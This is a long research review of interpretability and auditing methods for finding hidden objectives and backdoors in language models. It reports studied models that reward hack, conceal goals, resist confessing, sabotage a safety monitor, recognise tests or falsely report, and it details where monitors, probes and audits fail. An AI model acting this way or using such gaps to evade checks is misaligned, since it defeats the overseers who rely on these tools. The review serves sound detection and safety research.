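Keenan and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, using a score on which a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing method 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, their method averaged only 0.63 and the strongest alternative 0.59, perhaps partly because weakly planted backdoors often fail to work. They also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which a developer could not do without knowing which inputs contained a trigger.

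The method requires examples where the developer trusts both the output and the mechanism that produced it. If a harmful mechanism produced some of the trusted outputs, the detector would learn to treat it as normal. Detection got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger, but a model that had been deceiving its developers throughout could contaminate far more than 5%. *Watch the Weights* (2025) avoids the need for trusted examples by analysing the weights of models that have had additional training. It reports catching every use of a backdoor and 91% of queries about content a model had been trained to forget, with few false alarms.

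### False alarms

An alarm that sounds whenever the undescribed part is active would be useless for a language model, because a sparse autoencoder leaves some error on practically every token. The developer could instead run the explanation alongside the model and sound the alarm only when their outputs differ, which are the same cases the disagreement bound counts. But if they differed on 0.1% of inputs, a service with ten million requests a day would have 10,000 alarms a day, and in most of them the outputs might differ only by a synonym.

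Detectors that give a score have the same problem in another form, because someone has to choose the threshold. The table below assumes ten million requests a day, ten of them harmful. It also assumes a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 whose scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Harmful requests caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
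| 5% | 500,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.3 |

With an AUROC of 0.999, the detector would catch three or four of the ten at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. A developer can therefore have a detector with a nearly perfect AUROC and still have to choose between missed harm and an unmanageable number of alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a monitor that needs little compute to pick out suspicious cases and their more compute-intensive method to check them. This helps to the extent that the two methods raise false alarms on different inputs.

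ARC's rule can also produce false alarms on ordinary inputs. If a billion equally common mechanisms produce a behaviour and ε is one in a billion, the rule can drop any one of them, so every output raises an alarm. ARC considers this manageable because the developer can prepare the trusted set more carefully and lower ε. False alarms could be a bigger problem for language models if they rely on a long tail of rare heuristics. If such heuristics produced 5% of ordinary answers, and each accounted for a share smaller than ε, the service would again have 500,000 false alarms a day.

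ARC worries more about inputs that differ from the trusted set. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. If a thief then appears and the AI system stops him with a clever defence, the diamond is on camera for a new reason, so the alarm sounds as it would for a faked picture. Such an alarm would penalise a system for solving new problems.

ARC's tentative remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when the defence works, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief has to deceive each sensor separately. So the alarm could check whether the two readings share their usual cause, the diamond being safe, regardless of what kept it safe. Whether this works depends on details of an explanation method that ARC had not yet settled, so it put the idea aside until it had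 settled them.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error seems to offer a way to flag features that its dictionary lacks, since the reconstruction should be unusually bad when the model uses one. Anomaly detection in other fields has long relied on this idea. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the underlying assumption that a model trained to reconstruct normal data will reconstruct normal inputs better than abnormal ones.

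This may not hold for hidden mechanisms in language models. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in error size from the activations themselves, so a large error usually has an ordinary cause. A harmful mechanism may also combine features already in the dictionary. A model that plants a security flaw in a program would use many of the same features as one that writes the program honestly, and the dictionary might reconstruct the activations equally well in both cases.

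The comparison by Keenan and colleagues included a detector of this type, based on an older kind of autoencoder. It scored 0.96 on the fixed-phrase backdoor in Gemma once the model had learned it thoroughly, 0.45 on the software-engineer backdoor and 0.37 on the model trained to hide its activations. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate backdoored cases as less suspicious than normal ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on much more varied text might do better, but the 0.37 score is a poor sign for using reconstruction error to catch a model that hides its activations.

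The features may be a better signal than the error. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of image classifiers. They flagged an image if its active features differed too much from the average for the category the classifier had chosen. On images of things outside the classifier's categories, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.92 for one classifier, against 0.89 for the best alternative. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it still accepted 26% of the unusual ones, and 84% of those in the hardest collection.

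Even a perfect detector of this type would find only unusual inputs. ARC points out that a model can process an unusual input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave on a routine request.

### Running only the explained part

In 2025, Nanda argued online that interpretability was unlikely to detect deceptive AI reliably. In response, a reader suggested that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, which would remove any mechanism for deception in the other 0.1% without anyone having to find it. The reader hoped the remaining system would be good enough to automate research, or to oversee other models while people worked on understanding the rest.

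Removing the parts that the explanation does not cover is the most direct answer to the argument that absence claims need complete explanations. The developer would not have to show that the undescribed parts are harmless, because the deployed system would not contain them. The absence claim would then depend only on whether the descriptions are correct and whether the described parts are safe together.

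Nanda did not think that current explanations meet even the first of those conditions. He replied that sparse autoencoder reconstructions could "smuggle in lots of things", for example through the exact strengths of features, or through features that don't quite mean what researchers think they mean. A feature labelled "French text" shows whether the text is French, but its strength could be 0.731 or 0.732, and later layers might use the difference. If 100 features are active on a token and later layers can distinguish 1,000 strengths of each, the features can carry about 1,000 bits of information, of which the labels describe perhaps 100. A developer could remove the extra information by rounding every strength to "on" or "off", but the model would probably perform much worse.

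Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this. He would still worry that the understood 99.9% would include a very long tail of heuristics, and that many parts that each make sense on their own could combine to produce something unexpected. He thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could deliberately hide something in a system that people think they understand. His main objection was that he doubted anyone could reach 99.9%, but he thought the proposal would plausibly help if someone could.

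Running the explanation in place of the original network also changes which errors matter. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders, which are used to build replacement models, can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs. This is a wrong explanation of the original network, but if the developer runs the shortcuts instead, describing the system this way is accurate. The system is then a new model that may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so test results for the original don't automatically apply to it.

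### What the substitution costs

The proposal is only useful if the understood part still works well. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that when they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Running only the explained part would mean making this replacement at every layer, and the errors could accumulate.

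The damage is also uneven. One reading of the data, from the discussion of Wes Gurnee's post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, is that many substitutions do about as much damage as expected and many others do severe damage.

Larger dictionaries reduce the loss in performance but might not eliminate it. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to their results in which the share of variance left unexplained falls from about 26% with 100,000 features to 20% with ten million, and never goes below 18.6%. These figures measure reconstruction, so they don't translate directly into lost performance.

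Some of what is missing seems relevant to safety. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 set of results, compares detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, a detector using raw activations had an AUROC of 0.87, and one using sparse autoencoder features had 0.48. On Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was only 0.05. The features may make detection harder without losing the information altogether. If they do lose it, a model running on reconstructions could be worse than the original at recognising an attack.

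### Models trained to be explainable

Developers could avoid substitution by training a model whose parts are easy to explain. The weight-sparse models that Leo Gao cited in defence of ambitious interpretability are an attempt at this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron was therefore connected to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

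The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another detects which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

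The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that more text would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists. Longer lists also caused failures in ordinary models of similar ability. Supporting an absence claim requires this kind of prediction about untested inputs, though this one concerned a single mechanism in a small model.

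For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to explain but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both interpretability and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the model interpretable. Gemma 2 2B has more than two billion weights. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that the method comes at a "terrible cost". Barez and colleagues still listed the same limits in 2026.

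Later results on whether the explanations are correct are mixed. A 2026 replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main findings but presents evidence that the circuits don't match how the full model does the tasks. Fixing the rest of the network at average values might leave a circuit that can do the task by a method the full model doesn't use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can state and test the meaning of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This result bears more directly on an absence claim because the analysis doesn't start from a chosen task.

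Other designs may be more efficient because they make activations sparse instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons in each neuron layer are active at a time. The paper reports that a moderate increase in width could make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity, and suggests this as a route to larger interpretable models. The model's neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, although randomised networks have sometimes scored about as highly on such tests. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) points out that an earlier design, which passed activations through a wide dictionary at each layer, gave interpretable features in models with 410 million weights but did not address the inefficiency of those wide layers.

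If researchers could explain every nonzero weight in a sparse model and show that the explained parts were safe in combination, they could claim the model had no harmful mechanism without estimating what an unexplained remainder might contain. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. At nine connections a day, ten million nonzero weights would take one person more than 4,000 working years, so researchers would have to automate the work and check the automation.

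Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that convert the activations of one into those of the other. The results are preliminary. Even if the sparse model were fully explained, a claim about the dense model would hold only as far as the bridges were accurate, and any error in the bridges would add to what the explanation does not cover.

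## How well partial explanations find hidden problems in audits

Nobody can yet run a highly capable model on its explained parts alone, so developers have to search the whole model for problems. The more likely a search is to find a problem that exists, the more it should reassure developers when it finds nothing. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure that likelihood by planting faults in models and having auditors look for them.

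### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective of reward hacking, meaning earning high scores in training without doing what the developers want. At first the model readily revealed this objective, and they needed intensive further training to stop it from doing so.

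*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda (2025) says that some teams could use interpretability and others couldn't, and that those who could won. But Seth and Sankarapu describe the weaker team as the one without access to the training data. If that team lacked both the data and the interpretability tools, the result doesn't show how much the tools added.

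Nanda liked the experiment but considered the comparison a bit unfair, because researchers had spent a year getting good at using sparse autoencoders and had not put the same effort into debugging a model from its outputs. He said that people had since worked out how to replicate the interpretability team's work without sparse autoencoders. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

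All four of Marks's teams examined the same model, so their results show only how reliably skilled people find one particular fault. A developer with a new model needs to know what share of hidden faults an audit would find.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it many more models to examine. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or being loyal to a particular country.

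The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. One method had the model imitate evasive answers, while the other also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

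The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and usually had one additional tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each audit 16 times.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
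| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work without looking inside the model. They make it produce text in an unusual format, such as by continuing raw text, so that it reveals things it has learned to hide when answering as an assistant. The helper model writes many different prompts and collects the results. Without a helper, these tools were no better than ordinary chat, because the agent seldom used them well. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

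The agent also tried five tools that use the model's internals. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and one towards confessing. The others were a sparse autoencoder, a method that shows which word the model is closest to predicting partway through its calculation, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

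| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing as well | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | 3.8 points lower |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel out across all 56. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the loss. The other four tools averaged about three points above ordinary chat, compared with 16 to 22 points for the best tools without internal access.

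The internal tools helped in some cases. In one model that opposed the regulation of AI, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits using ordinary chat and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model showed its bias. But the agent succeeded in 14 audits with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use internals. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent usually found that behaviour when it had the model write the user's messages, because the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic.

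A tool can also surface the right evidence without the auditing agent understanding it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In the earlier breakdown of detection power, this is a failure to recognise evidence that the tool captured and the agent looked at. A more complete dictionary would not have fixed this, though a better agent might have. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model as their agent, and they expect a tool's packaging to matter less as agents improve.

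Repeating the same kind of audit may add little, because the agent tends to miss the same faults each time. In the benchmark, the agent using ordinary chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Its overall rate of 35.5% averages faults that it nearly always finds with others that it usually misses. With Petri's transcripts, the agent had a lower overall success rate, but it found the tendency to defer in 41 of 64 audits and the concern for animal welfare in only 37. A developer who used both methods would catch more than the overall rates suggest.

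If a model will reveal its behaviour to anyone who asks well, an internal tool may seem useful only because its users asked better questions. *Pando*, another 2026 benchmark, accounts for this by comparing models that explain their decisions truthfully, models that give no explanation and models that give a false one. An agent sees ten questions with the model's answers, sometimes along with the output of an internal tool, and has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model's explanations were truthful, prompting alone did at least as well as every internal method. The cases with missing or false explanations matter most for finding a hidden objective.

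### False alarms

The AuditBench scores don't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that gives ten guesses, one of them right, scores the same as one that names the behaviour immediately. The researchers also told the agent to find the planted behaviour, so it knew there was one. A developer with a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and an agent that must always give ten guesses will give ten for a harmless model too.

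The success rates therefore can't be used directly in the earlier calculation, which also needs a false-alarm rate. If the rate were 5%, as in that example, a clean result from an audit with 58% power would lower a 10% probability of a hidden objective to about 4.7%. On the hardest models, those trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that power and the same false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 8.3%.

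The internal tools also produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating the differences between the steered and unsteered answers. But some suspicions that the judge counted as wrong may have been correct, because the original Llama model had flaws that the researchers did not plant or remove.

One of Anthropic's audits included harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. When someone asked one of these three to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, its fix made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection.

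An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. He correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs and which were harmless. He estimated the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's summaries and scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when summarising thousands of them.

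This audit looked only at behaviour, but the same thing could happen to an examination of millions of features. The sample is also tiny. With three successes out of three, we can be 95% confident only that detection power exceeds 37%, as in Anthropic's hypothetical safety case. With two harmless models cleared out of two, we can be equally confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 78%. One of the harmless models also misbehaved, giving a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Treutlein and colleagues think the saboteurs would have been trivial to find from their scores if the harmless models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released ones.

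### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

Auditors sometimes know exactly what they are looking for, and this changes which tool is best. If they have examples of the problem, they can train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold:

alarm if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

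Training sets the probe's weights to best separate the examples with the problem from those without it. The probe can use anything in the activation, including whatever a sparse autoencoder would fail to reconstruct.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well the two methods detect whether a user wants something harmful, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in them. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises not seen in training.

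Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of example. A probe that used one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of example. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation did significantly worse on the new kinds of example than a probe trained on the original activation. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent that a safety monitor needed for this task. The researchers couldn't tell why. The model may have a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to learn, or it may have no such concept, in which case the probe was combining many smaller clues.

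Other groups got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on some tasks that had seemed to suit them, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, found that probes on raw activations predicted the models' tool-use decisions better than probes on sparse autoencoder features did, on every measure and for both models. The study still used the features because people can inspect them to find out why an alarm was raised.

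A probe detects a pattern without explaining the mechanism behind it. Its weights show that activations differ when a request is harmful, but not whether the model uses that difference, how it computes it, or whether the probe has learned something that merely correlates with harm. In Smith and colleagues' data, the harmful and harmless requests came from two collections with different formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets, so a probe could score well by detecting the formatting. Sparse autoencoder features made this obvious, and the researchers corrected the data before running the comparison. They thought they could probably have found the problem by other means with more time.

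A negative result from a probe has the same limitation. A probe for deception can show that one learned pattern is absent from the model's activations, but a model that deceives in a way the training examples did not include may not produce that pattern. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic tests, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That is good evidence about the kinds of deception in those tests. But researchers need examples of a fault to train a probe for it, and auditors looking for a hidden objective don't know what it is. Smith and colleagues still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful in such searches.

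### Internal evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has moved from writing hypothetical safety cases to publishing assessments of its real models, and the role of interpretability in these assessments shows how far a developer has been willing to rely on it. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) called the report an early pilot, and no decision under its safety policy yet depended on it.

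The pilot apparently used no interpretability methods. In a talk about it, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said the team had originally planned three independent arguments: that the model was incapable of serious sabotage, that it did not intend to commit it, and that the company would stop it if it tried. The first was already doubtful for simple kinds of sabotage, and the company lacked some of the systems it would need for the third. The second almost worked, but the team couldn't rule out rare failures in which something in a conversation makes the model depart from its normal character. Bowman said the team also learned from writing the report which interpretability methods, previously a low priority, could make parts of the argument much stronger.

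Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes internal evidence in its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous "coherent" goals, meaning harmful goals that it would pursue consistently across many situations. The argument is that models trained as Opus 4.6 was are unlikely to develop such goals, that the company's tests found no sign of them, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic says that none of these points is enough alone.

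Interpretability contributed in two ways. First, researchers steered the model's activations to make it less likely to recognise tests, and ran most of the important behavioural tests with and without this steering. This extends the method that Lindsey's team used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic still calls test recognition the biggest challenge for its assessments. Second, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks exploring the model's internals, by hand and with semi-automated tools.

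Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught harmful goals active in a broad variety of situations. It doesn't consider it likely that the investigation would have caught a goal active only in situations the researchers did not study. It expects narrow faults such as backdoors to be especially hard to catch, and it assumes in the rest of the report that some rare misbehaviour remains undiscovered. For that risk, the company relies on monitoring, security measures and the model's limited ability to carry out long plans unnoticed.

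A goal that affects a model's behaviour in many situations has many chances to appear in a partial search, so failing to find one is better evidence of absence than failing to find a mechanism that rarely acts. But "likely" is Anthropic's judgement, and nobody has measured how reliably this kind of investigation detects such goals. Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying a model on its own, and compares this to neuroscience's inability to rule out deception in people.

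The measurements in the report concern Anthropic's auditing methods as a whole, most of which look at behaviour.

| Exercise | Faulty models | Faults found | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, one Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden objective | 1 | 1, by three of four teams | – |
| Automated agent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 models instructed to behave oddly | 10 | 7 | – |
| Automated agent and brief human review, Claude Sonnet 4 models affected by reward hacking | 4 | 4 | 4, with lesser problems in all of them |
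| Automated agent and human review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs | 3 | 3 | 2, neither flagged |

Anthropic concludes that its methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours in these studies. They found 15 of 18. Even if the 18 models were a fair sample of real faults, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the methods detect more than about 62% of such faults. One of the three misses was a model that quietly did poor research, a failure that the risk report is meant to address and that an auditor could mistake for lack of ability. All the models were also weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not repeated the whole set of exercises with its latest tools or on models as capable as the one it was assessing.

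METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the same model and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). METR reviewed Anthropic's account of its internal examination but did not repeat the examination. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the most convincing results from probes and internal audits required the model's weights or activations, which independent verifiers don't have under current laws. They propose adding such internal evidence to the voluntary arrangements through which outside organisations already test models before release.

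Anthropic's later reports cover models that are better at things that would worry an auditor. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, separately assesses the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason without showing its reasoning, both of which affect whether it could hide a goal during an audit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how the company's second full risk report, covering February to July 2026, raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

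### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Every estimate of detection power above comes from faults that researchers planted. A fault that arose by accident during training might be easier or harder to find.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than those that arise on their own, because researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of extra training. Minder and colleagues, cited in AuditBench, found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. An auditor who compares the model before and after can sometimes tell what the extra training was about. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a concentrated trace.

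The way a behaviour is planted also has a large effect on how often audits find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents and imitated evasive answers, but 22.2% for those that learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing. The same 14 behaviours were planted in both groups. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models for a clinical setting. When it worked from outputs alone, it was much more successful with models that more readily put their bias into words (correlation 0.79). Measured detection power therefore partly depends on how readily the planted model describes its behaviour, and a developer who chose a model that does so readily could get a misleadingly reassuring figure.

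Anthropic's experience suggests that some natural faults could be easier to find. Its researchers have struggled to produce a model that is consistently and subtly misaligned. The models they trained to lie admitted lying when questioned, and a model affected by reward hacking misbehaved inconsistently, without pursuing any single goal. If natural faults tend to look like this, auditors will see signs of them in ordinary behaviour. This reasoning is weaker for future models, which may be more consistent and better at concealment. Any subtle and consistent fault that already exists would also be the least likely to have been noticed.

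The four Claude Sonnet 4 models in the third exercise are the closest to models with real faults, because they came from realistic variations on Anthropic's normal training. The automated audit rated each one as less well aligned than its comparison model, and a short human review found deception serious enough to have triggered a major investigation. These results are encouraging for behavioural audits of models with widespread problems, but they don't measure the internal tools separately.

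The best evidence about those tools is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and found that reading a model's activations gave their CHIVE pipeline no benefit. They chose these tools because auditors had used them successfully on models with planted behaviours, whereas nobody had planted the behaviours in CHIVE. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a function called with the values 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

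The tools did not help agents from three different companies predict such changes more accurately, even after the researchers let another AI model spend a night trying to improve how the agent used each tool. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, such as a fact the model had memorised, but in other cases they missed the cause or misled the agent, which offset the benefit. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But the outputs of the tool that writes ordinary language described the feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

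The difference in results could come from the task as well as from the origin of the behaviour, so it doesn't show that internal tools work only on planted faults. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal. The conversation may contain most of what an agent needs to predict the edit, while a hidden goal might not show up in it at all. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed only tools that read activations, because a tool that changes them could carry out the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. This excluded steering, the internal method that exposed the unreliable test result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had planted that model's ability to recognise tests, but its misbehaviour rate had already dropped to a suspicious 0%, which gave the researchers a clue about where to look. They might not have such a clue with a well-hidden objective.
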